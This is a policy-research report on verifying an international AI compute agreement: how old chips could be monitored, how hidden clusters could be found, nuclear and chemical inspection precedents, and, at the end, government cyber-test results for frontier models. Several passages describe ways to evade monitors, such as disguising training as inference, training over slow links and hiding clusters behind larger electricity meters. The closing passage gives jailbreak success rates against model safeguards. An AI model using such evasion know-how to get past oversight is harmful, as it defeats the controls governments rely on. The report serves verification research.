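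An agreement could also keep old chips in commercial use for longer. They lose value quickly today because better ones keep arriving. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026, most of Nvidia's AI revenue came from its newer B300 and less than a tenth from the H100. If manufacturers had to stop making new AI chips, customers would have nothing better to switch to, and owners would probably keep their H100s running until they broke.

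### The dilution argument

Even if old chips keep working, they could soon make up a tiny share of the world's computing capacity. If the stock kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, today's chips would make up about 33% of the total after one year, 11% after two and 4% after three. A rule that covered only new chips would then apply to about 96% of capacity within three years, without anyone having to search for old ones.

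The share of later computing capacity that today's chips would provide depends on growth that an agreement might be meant to stop. The table shows this share, starting from 40 million H100-equivalents, a rough guess at the stock in late 2026, and ignoring chip failures. The middle column assumes that manufacturers keep adding 26 million H100-equivalents a year, about what they sold in the past year.

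| Years from now | Stock triples every year | Production stays at its current level | Production stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 61% | 100% |
| 2 | 11% | 43% | 100% |
| 3 | 4% | 34% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 24% | 100% |

Old chips will make up a third of the world's computing capacity after three years if production holds steady, and all of it if production stops.

Old capacity is the same in every column. If 9% of chips failed each year, the original 40 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 30 million after three years and 25 million after five, however many new chips factories made. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how much of that capacity is unmonitored.

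Better algorithms could make the old chips more dangerous even as their number falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability drops by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a stock that loses 9% of its chips each year can still do about 2.7 times as much useful training as the year before.

There is a reasonable case for judging old chips by their share of total computing capacity. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, argue that better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing capacity. Those actors will probably stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, so an agreement may only need to govern the frontier as it advances. If that is right, a hidden cluster of old chips becomes less worrying each year.

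The argument works for an agreement that lets the frontier advance under supervision, but not for one that freezes it. Under a freeze, the defenders have no stronger models coming, and a cluster that can exceed the ceiling today can still exceed it in five years. Aarne and Petrie themselves would register old chips and keep them under some oversight rather than rely on dilution, even if every new chip came with safeguards.

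### Watching the building

Monitors have to establish where a chip is and what it is doing. Some existing chips can help a little. The H100, for example, has a secret key built in at the factory and can prove which software it has loaded. But Nvidia designed these features to protect cloud customers from one another. They offer much less protection against an owner who can open the chip, so monitors would have to put most of their equipment around the chip.

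Inspectors are the simplest option. They can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register such as the one in MIRI's draft, and install cameras to check that nobody removes or rewires anything. They need access to the building but almost no new technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expect a site to need many inspectors at first. Inspectors could later return for random checks or when the operator replaced equipment. Seals, cameras and vibration sensors can detect tampering without revealing what the chips are computing, so the owner gives away few secrets.

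For the same reason, these tools can't distinguish training from inference. An inspector who reads the code can, but the code and weights are what developers most want to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector review the code once, while instruments record the chips' power use and network traffic during permitted work. After that, inspectors would check only that new readings matched the recorded ones, and would ask to see the code again if they differed much. Nobody knows how stable the readings would be, and a company that updated its models every few weeks might need frequent code reviews.

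Without a code review, the readings are easier to fake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but the software was tested on data from cooperative users. A developer trying to avoid detection could make training look like inference by running it perhaps 20% less efficiently, a loss that a government could easily tolerate.

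Switching the chips off avoids this problem, but it also stops every service that runs on them. Inspectors would have to check backup generators as well as the main supply, which they could partly do from outside with heat cameras. If the same building houses computers for banks or hospitals, the operator has to put those computers on a separate power supply first.

### Limiting the network

Large training runs spread a model's training data across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging corrections to the weights. Inference needs much less communication because a small group of chips can hold a whole model, and only questions and answers have to pass in and out. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate quickly within pods of about 128 chips but very slowly with everything outside their pod.

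The limit would have to be very low. Harack and colleagues give the example of one megabit per second, which is slower than most home internet connections. At that speed, it would take about six months to send one full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction. The same connection could carry around 30,000 tokens of text a second.

Such a slow link would also block some legitimate work. Loading a one-terabyte model through it would take three months, so inspectors would have to let operators bring in new models another way, perhaps on drives. Services that handle images or video might not work at all.

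The method needs modified network equipment, plus cameras or inspectors to make sure nobody plugs in another cable. It doesn't need new AI chips or access to anyone's code, which makes it one of the most practical options for old hardware.

The main weakness of limiting connection speed is that researchers are getting better at training over slow connections. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, was trained with updates exchanged only once every 38 minutes. A limit of one megabit per second leaves a large margin for such advances, but a higher limit, chosen to allow video, would leave less.

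A pod can also train a model by itself, and one with 128 H100s would reach MIRI's ceiling in about three months. A pod of 16 would need two years, but serving millions of people from pods that small would probably be slow and expensive.

The limits may not stop much post-training either. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, chips spend much of their time generating text. Isolated pods could generate that text and send back only the results.

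### Rerunning declared work

An operator could instead show what its chips had done. It would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the weights. Inspectors would pick short stretches of the run at random and repeat them on other chips. If a repeated stretch produced the same weights as the next snapshot, the operator had probably done the work it declared.

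Repeating short stretches takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but the calculation has to be almost exactly reproducible, which current hardware doesn't guarantee. No developer would hand its weights to a rival government, so Harack and colleagues propose running the check in a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and control jointly, and that releases only the result. They think construction could start at once, but they know of no public solution to some of the security problems, and they regard the feasibility of such a site as a major uncertainty for AI verification.

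Rerunning an operator's declared work confirms only that work. To show that its chips did nothing else, the operator has to account for nearly all of their time. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, leaving 1% of that time unexplained is equivalent to leaving 1,000 H100s unmonitored, and those could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

Getting below 1% would be hard. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that officially took 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could claim to have repeated calculations but have used the time for something else. Network limits don't have this weakness, because a pod that can't exchange data fast enough can't join a large run, whatever its owner declares.

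### Sealing the chips in a box

Sealing a server inside a tamper-resistant box could add some safeguards that old chips lack. A small security processor in the box would check the data going in and out. It could count operations, enforce a network limit or save evidence for a later rerun. The box could disable the chips if someone broke into it. Researchers call this kind of design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

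The chips inside the box don't need to be trustworthy, so the method could work on hardware from any manufacturer. But rival governments would have to trust the box and its processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been sabotaged, inspectors who tested one in every thousand devices would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

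At eight chips to a box, the roughly 20 million physical AI chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025 would alone need 2.5 million boxes. Finishing in two years would mean installing about 3,400 a day. The boxes would also have to let out a lot of heat, and Ansari points out that nobody has published how much they would slow the chips down. The parties would probably start with the largest clusters and might never reach the smallest.

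### Checking location by software

Some existing chips could report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

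The check shows only where a chip is, so a chip that responds from the right city could still be training a forbidden model. The check also relies on the chip's key staying secret, because an owner who extracted it could move the chip and leave another machine behind to respond in its place. Isolated military networks couldn't use the check without some connection to the outside. These limits would make it more useful for deciding which sites to inspect than for replacing inspections.

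### How soon the methods could be ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave time estimates for these methods in November 2024. Ansari later sorted 20 hardware-related methods into four levels of readiness:

| Method | Estimated time in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Rating by Ansari |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and cameras | Under 1 year | Deployable now |
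| Powering off | Under 1 year | No separate rating |
| Network limits outside the chip | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | 2–4 years | Near-term |
| Rerunning declared training | 1–5 years | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEGs | 2–5 years | Needs research and development |

The estimated time to develop FlexHEGs depends on the design. A box around existing chips could take less than two years to design and test, and the parties would then have to install it. Building the same protection into new AI chips might take three to five years.

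Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, while Ansari concludes that the methods treaties need most are the least mature. These findings are compatible because the agreements that Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today are mostly about sharing knowledge or pooling resources. A limit on training would need rules on what data centres compute, which they say states cannot verify today but could after five years of serious effort.

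They disagree mainly about which technology to wait for. Ansari gives most weight to features built into the chip, such as a tamper-resistant counter of operations. He cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough new chips to replace old ones. Harack and colleagues also expect new on-chip features to take years, so they emphasise equipment outside the chip, which engineers might design and install in as little as several months. They think that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work.

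Harack and colleagues' approach is more relevant to old chips, because new chip designs can't change existing hardware. But their timetable assumes that governments are determined to make the approach work, and it depends on a neutral data centre that may be impossible to secure. Ansari's ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and he chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Neither set of estimates comes from a trial in which a government tried to cheat.

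The four-year replacement estimate also assumes a growing market. If an agreement let manufacturers replace only the chips that failed, at 9% a year, just 31% of the stock would have the new features after four years. A limit on production would therefore delay the adoption of the chips that are easiest to monitor. The parties could avoid this by letting owners exchange working old chips for new ones of equal capacity. Once factories had a design that both sides trusted, they could replace 40 million H100-equivalents in about 18 months at the current rate of production.

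Waiting is also risky. Governments can require safeguards in new chips because a few companies make nearly all of them. Ansari suggests that this leverage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones, as China builds up its own chip industry and training becomes easier to spread across many sites.

### Keeping old chips in well-regulated data centres

Aarne and Petrie discuss restricting chips without built-in guarantees to well-regulated data centres, where guards, cameras and inspectors would provide the protection that the chips lack. New chips with trustworthy built-in safeguards could go to a wider range of places.

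The parties would begin with a census based on chip makers' sales records and any existing government registers. Owners would have to register old chips, and inspectors would make random visits to check that each chip was still where it should be and not part of an unregistered cluster. Some chips could go back for retrofitting. Aarne and Petrie would set the threshold for registration fairly low, because keeping a chip on a list takes little effort and makes it much easier to add stricter controls later.

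Monitoring looks feasible for most of the world's AI computing capacity, since five American companies own more than 70% of it and already keep it in large, guarded buildings. These companies would mainly have to admit inspectors and stop selling old chips to buyers outside the system. The sales restriction would hurt universities and companies in poorer countries, which often rely on second-hand hardware. They would have to rent capacity remotely or wait for new chips with safeguards.

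The plan also depends on the cooperation of the government that controls the territory. If it expelled the inspectors, an old chip protected only by cameras would keep working. A sealed box could require a new licence every few weeks and disable the chip if none arrived, so the parties might want to fit boxes first in the countries they trusted least. But those governments would be the least likely to agree unless everyone else's chips went into boxes at the same time.

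## Whether declarations of existing chips can be checked

Cameras, network limits and sealed boxes only work on chips that inspectors know about. Inspectors would learn about existing chips mainly from each party's first declaration. That declaration has to be correct, meaning that the party has the chips it listed and uses them as it said, and complete, meaning that it left none out. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) takes this distinction from arms control.

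Inspectors can confirm that a declaration is correct by visiting the buildings it lists. They have to infer from other evidence that it is complete, because any missing chips are somewhere else.

Later declarations are easier to check if the parties track new chips from the factory, but any chips missing from the first list will be missing from every later one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare controlling chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, and conclude that finding hidden chips is the most likely to become impossible as smaller clusters become dangerous.

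### What a hidden 1% could do

Suppose the parties declare 99% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025. The missing 1% is 200,000. At the MIRI draft's assumed speed of 10^15 useful FLOP per second per chip, they could do this:

200,000 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second

10^24 FLOP ÷ (2 × 10^20) = 5,000 seconds, or about 1.4 hours

10^26 FLOP ÷ (2 × 10^20) = 500,000 seconds, or about 6 days

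A declaration that was 99% complete could still leave enough chips undeclared to exceed the draft's 10^24 FLOP ceiling within hours. A real run would take longer, especially if the chips were spread over many sites.

Hiding that many chips would take a lot of work, though. Parshall estimates that an H100 uses about 1.6 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included, so 200,000 of them would draw around 325 megawatts, the same amount of power as 270,000 American homes. The party would have to conceal 20 sites of 10,000 chips each, or 12,500 sites of 16 each. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity, perhaps a little over half as much.

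### Production and sales records

Inspectors would probably start with factory output. They could add up every AI chip ever made, subtract the declared ones and look for the rest. Under the MIRI draft, authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point.

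Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public data, without access to company records, to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would identify many of these owners too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder, and Epoch AI has located facilities that hold only about 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

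The totals themselves are uncertain. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. Its count leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract retired chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it had subtracted Oracle's chips from a residual category. The error had inflated its estimate of the world's stock by about a million H100-equivalents, five times as many as the hidden 1%.

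Inspectors with access to invoices would do much better, but they would still have trouble with timing. Manufacturers sell roughly half a million H100-equivalents a week, so if a seller and a buyer closed their books a week apart, the difference could exceed the hidden 1%. Production is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Sales records also don't distinguish chips waiting to be installed from chips hidden at a secret site.

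Matching individual serial numbers would solve most of these problems. Inspectors would then have a list of missing chips, each with a last known buyer, instead of a gap between two totals. This works best for chips made by foreign companies. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would depend on Chinese factories' records, which the Chinese government could alter.

### Smuggled chips

The largest known gap in the sales records is chips smuggled to China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

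Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It started with indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that dealers allegedly diverted or that auditors couldn't find. Adjusting this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave about 530,000. Epoch AI also multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gave about 700,000. It is somewhat reassuring that the two estimates roughly agree, but they use some of the same cases. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

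Earlier estimates are similar and just as uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated the number for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Scher and colleagues say that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China this way.

Customs data can show inspectors where to look for undeclared chips. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries sometimes classify or value the same goods differently, so inspectors can treat a gap like this as a reason to investigate but can't convert it directly into a number of chips.

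Even the manufacturer can struggle to count chips it has sold. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing capacity to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't published the number it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. About a year after the audit, outsiders still can't tell whether the other 50,000 or so chips are missing.

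Grunewald's account of another case suggests that inspectors could check chip purchases against the buyer's electricity supply. A company in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An inspector making that comparison would have noticed the discrepancy very quickly.

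China's declaration could include smuggled chips. Selling them isn't illegal in China, and the government could order their owners to report them. But American inspectors couldn't easily check the list, because the sales records end at a shell company in another country.

### Which methods find which clusters

In Appendix D of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues rate methods of finding chips by the size of the cluster. They do this separately for foreign inspectors and for a party's own authorities. The table gives the cluster sizes, in H100-equivalents, at which they consider the main methods very useful or somewhat useful:

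| Method | Foreign inspectors | A party's own authorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory reports by owners | Very useful from 16 | Very useful from 16 |
| Production and sales records | Very useful from 16 | Very useful from 1,000, somewhat at 16 and 100 |
| Visits to the site | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful from 10,000, somewhat at 1,000 | Very useful from 10,000, somewhat at 1,000 |
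| Electricity monitoring | Very useful from 10,000 | Somewhat useful from 10,000 |
| Interviews and informants | Somewhat useful from 16 | Very useful from 100, somewhat at 16 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Very useful from 16 | Somewhat useful from 16 |
| Monitoring the black market | Very useful from 16 to 10,000 | Very useful at 16 and 100, somewhat at 1,000 |

Some of these ratings seem to overstate what foreign inspectors could do. Inspectors would receive owners' reports through the government they suspect of cheating, and that government could also falsify its own companies' sales records. Below 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would mostly rely on paperwork, access to buildings or someone willing to talk.

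Satellites are of little use for finding small data centres, which look like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s need large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 typically uses air-cooled equipment that is harder to distinguish from that of neighbouring buildings, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. The 10,000 figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. These estimates come from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

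### Electricity

Scher and colleagues expect electricity monitoring to help only with clusters of at least 10,000 chips. The methods they consider include spotting transmission lines from space and inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that it hasn't been converted into a data centre. Parshall finds that an electricity company's own meters could reveal much smaller clusters.

A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, roughly 20 times as much as an average American home, so it would stand out clearly on a residential meter. Plenty of businesses use that much, but most close at night. Their average load is typically about half their peak load, while a training cluster runs at nearly full power around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month. Inspectors could visit every building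 with a load that steady.

Electricity companies have detected hidden power use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro, the local utility, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

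A careful cheat would put the cluster on the same electricity meter as a customer that uses far more power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip cluster and could therefore hide one. Inspectors would have to choose among these sites at random. If a covert training run needs *k* sites and inspectors visit a fraction *f* of all possible hosts, their chance of finding at least one of the *k* sites is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

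The table shows how many visits they would need for a 95% chance of catching the run within two years. The first row applies Parshall's method to the MIRI draft's ceiling:

| Size of the covert run (FLOP) | Sites of 16 H100s needed | Random inspections a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 2 | About 91,000 |
| 10^25 | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | About 2,600 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | About 270 |

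For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A large covert run is easier to catch than a small one because it needs more hosts, so the MIRI draft's low ceiling is very hard to verify this way.

These numbers hold only if an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If small clusters can hide inside much larger hosts than Parshall's basic scenario allows, the figure for 10^26 FLOP rises to about 6,700. Parshall also leaves out clusters that generate their own power and assumes honest meter readings. The method is much better at catching companies than states, because a government hiding its own project could alter the readings or keep inspectors from seeing them.

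### Informants and challenge inspections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers three ways of learning about hidden chips from people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three have long precedents and need little new technology. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Other countries also can't easily check evidence from national intelligence.

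Spreading chips over many sites makes a secret harder to keep. A run across 131 hosts would involve the owners of the buildings, electricians and internet providers. Parshall expects each 16-chip cluster to need about one repair visit a year, and the visits together would keep one or two technicians busy full-time. A government could avoid many of these outsiders by putting the chips on a military base.

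Inspectors who receive a tip can ask for a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI draft, the host country must admit them within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This matters because 16 H100s fit in two servers, which a small team could load into a van.

The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country unless the council changes the limit. If inspectors used all 20 on randomly chosen American hosts, they would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 131 sites. Challenge inspections are useful for following up good intelligence, but they can't replace a domestic programme with thousands of visits.

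### North Korea's plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the same problem with nuclear material. North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992, and the country submitted its initial report to the IAEA on 4 May. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated, from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

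IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste that the operation supposedly left behind, and the two didn't match. The agency's analyses pointed to several operations rather than one, and the composition of the waste implied that North Korea had plutonium it hadn't declared. But the IAEA couldn't tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. The difference matters because the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

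The IAEA asked to visit two sites in North Korea that seemed to store nuclear waste. North Korea refused, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general invoked a special procedure for demanding access, but the agency still didn't get it.

In May 1994, while North Korea was removing the fuel from its reactor, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors wanted to measure selected rods to reconstruct how the reactor had operated. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported the agency's warning that it would lose the opportunity within days, but North Korea continued removing the fuel. Years later, the IAEA still couldn't verify that North Korea's 1992 declaration was correct and complete. By September 2022, its inspectors had had no access to any site in the country for more than 13 years, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

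### South Africa's uranium

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement on 16 September 1991. It had already dismantled six nuclear weapons and an unfinished seventh, melted the uranium into ingots and put them in a safe. It then listed the ingots in its initial inventory but not the dismantled weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't require it to declare.

Inspectors could weigh the ingots, but they couldn't tell from the weight whether South Africa had kept some uranium back. Demetrius Perricos, who led the agency's inspections, recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that his colleagues had just concluded from the cases of Iraq and North Korea that checking what a country declared wasn't enough.

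The IAEA's inspectors therefore tried to work out how much uranium South Africa had ever enriched. The natural uranium that goes into an enrichment plant should equal the enriched uranium and depleted waste that come out, plus losses. South Africa gave the IAEA a separate report on the completeness of its inventory, covering past production, transfers and imports. The inspectors could also visit every place they asked to see, including closed facilities.

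President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993, and the agency extended its investigation to cover it. On 19 August 1994 the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled all the weapons, and said it had no sign of any remaining sensitive parts. The process took almost three years. South African History Online notes that some independent researchers still question how much highly enriched uranium the country produced. The agency has kept the quantities secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

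### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, and by June 2014 foreign ships had taken the last of the declared chemicals out of the country.

The OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, then formed a team to examine the declaration. The team took samples and found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none. The government amended its declaration more than a dozen times, often after inspectors had confronted it with evidence. Over ten years the team raised 26 problems and settled only seven. In April 2017, while this work was under way, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government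 responsible.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities invited the inspectors back, and in 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared. Work to establish what was there has continued.

### Why South Africa's declaration held up

South Africa's leaders had already decided to give up their weapons and wanted other countries to believe them. They kept production records and opened every site. Samples from North Korea proved that its declaration was wrong but didn't show what the right one would be, and North Korea refused access to the places that could have settled the question. Syria let inspectors in, but they had to work during a civil war, with few original documents, while the government hid part of the programme. Better laboratory techniques wouldn't have solved the problem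 in either North Korea or Syria.

AI chips would be easier to trace than nuclear material in one way, because most of the world's supply comes from a few companies that keep sales records, whereas North Korea and South Africa made their nuclear material in their own plants. Inspectors could compare a Chinese declaration with the records of Nvidia and TSMC, neither of which China controls.

A missing chip leaves less evidence than missing plutonium. Separating plutonium from spent fuel produces waste that inspectors can sample years later, but a chip that has finished a forbidden training run looks like any other chip, and its owner can wipe the server. Inspectors would need to preserve electricity data, purchase records and shipping documents before anyone had a reason to get rid of them.

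The United States and China would also have a stronger motive to hide something than South Africa did, because a secret cluster would be valuable as insurance against the other's cheating. The motive would be stronger still if the agreement required declared chips to be destroyed, since a party could keep chips by not declaring them. If owners could keep using declared chips, a party would lose fairly little by being honest.

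### How much error is tolerable

The margin of error has to be a number of chips, not a percentage. One way to set it is to ask how many chips a cheat could hide and still need a full year to exceed the training ceiling, so that other countries had time to notice. The table uses the MIRI draft's assumed speed:

| Training ceiling (FLOP) | Hidden H100s that would need a year to reach it | Share of 20 million |
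| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 32 | 0.00016% |
| 10^25 | 320 | 0.0016% |
| 10^26 | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 10^27 | 32,000 | 0.16% |

No estimate of the world's total chips will be accurate to 0.00016%. Even chip-by-chip records would presumably contain more errors than that, from lost paperwork and mistyped serial numbers. An agreement with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would therefore depend on finding small clusters directly, and nobody has shown that inspectors can do this in a country where the government is helping to hide them.

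*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, at which checking declarations looks much more manageable. A single site with 32,000 H100s is large enough that satellites would usually detect it if nobody were hiding it. A cheater could split the chips between several buildings and train more slowly, but would then need more hosts and accomplices. The number of undeclared chips that could be tolerated would still fall as algorithms improved.

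Inspectors also need to detect undeclared chips inside declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data centre's actual power use with what its declared chips should draw. At a site with 100,000 declared H100s, 1,000 undeclared ones would add about 1% to power use, which normal variation could easily hide. Counting the chips in person is slower but more reliable.

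### Amnesty for late declarations

Some owners will miss the first deadline because they forgot a server room, and others because they hoped to keep their chips hidden. An agreement has to specify how to treat owners who declare their chips late.

Parshall uses a simple rule for when a rational actor cheats. Cheating pays if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the penalty is four times the gain, for example, inspectors need at least a 20% chance of catching the cheat. For someone who already has hidden chips, the rule changes slightly, because coming forward may have a cost of its own. Staying silent pays if

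chance of being caught < (gain + cost of coming forward) ÷ (gain + penalty)

With a full amnesty, owners who come forward face no penalty, and a 20% chance of inspectors finding them is still enough to make them do so. If the penalty for coming forward equals the original gain, inspectors need a 40% chance. If it equals the penalty for being caught, owners will stay silent unless they are certain that inspectors will find them. An amnesty therefore lets an agreement work with weaker detection, which is useful because small clusters are hard to detect.

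An amnesty with no deadline would encourage owners to hide their chips and declare them only if inspectors were close to finding them. An amnesty would work better if it had a fixed deadline and covered only chips that inspectors hadn't already asked about. Syria could keep correcting its chemical weapons declaration after inspectors found something, so it had little reason to volunteer anything before then.

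Governments could also pay owners to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips outright, with a lower price for broken ones, and subsidising electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities. Chinese owners of smuggled chips might still hesitate to declare them, because the serial numbers could help American prosecutors identify the dealers who diverted them. The United States would need to promise not to use the declarations as evidence, which Congress might find hard to accept.

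An amnesty would help most with companies, universities and dealers that have a few racks of chips they are reluctant to explain. It probably wouldn't persuade a government to reveal a reserve it had hidden on purpose, although a new government that inherited one, as Syria's inherited hidden chemical weapons in 2024, might welcome the chance to declare it.

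## Whether existing models are safe to keep running

Even if an agreement located every AI chip, it would still have to settle what people may run on the chips. The MIRI draft allows people to run any existing model, based on a judgement that Scher and colleagues made about the models of August 2025. They thought controls on use would be needed for models that could cause a catastrophe, and also for models that could do a substantial part of AI research, because better algorithms would weaken the limits on hardware.

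Sixteen months later, there is evidence on both.

### Hacking

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests how well models can break into computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder simulations. The toughest is Zero Energy, which, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, has stronger security controls and no weakness that the designers planted for models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

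| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive said he had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. The security company Irregular got more mixed results on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top category,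 "Elite".

Even so, OpenAI already sells GPT-6.2 Astra, which both the company and the institute judge to meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI applies that label to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. The MIRI draft's limits on training would let OpenAI continue running the model, and they don't require the company to keep the safeguards.

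Those safeguards help, but some forbidden requests still get through. When OpenAI tested known tricks for getting round them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of getting at least one request through in eight tries. But a long attack needs many requests to get through, and OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers risky.

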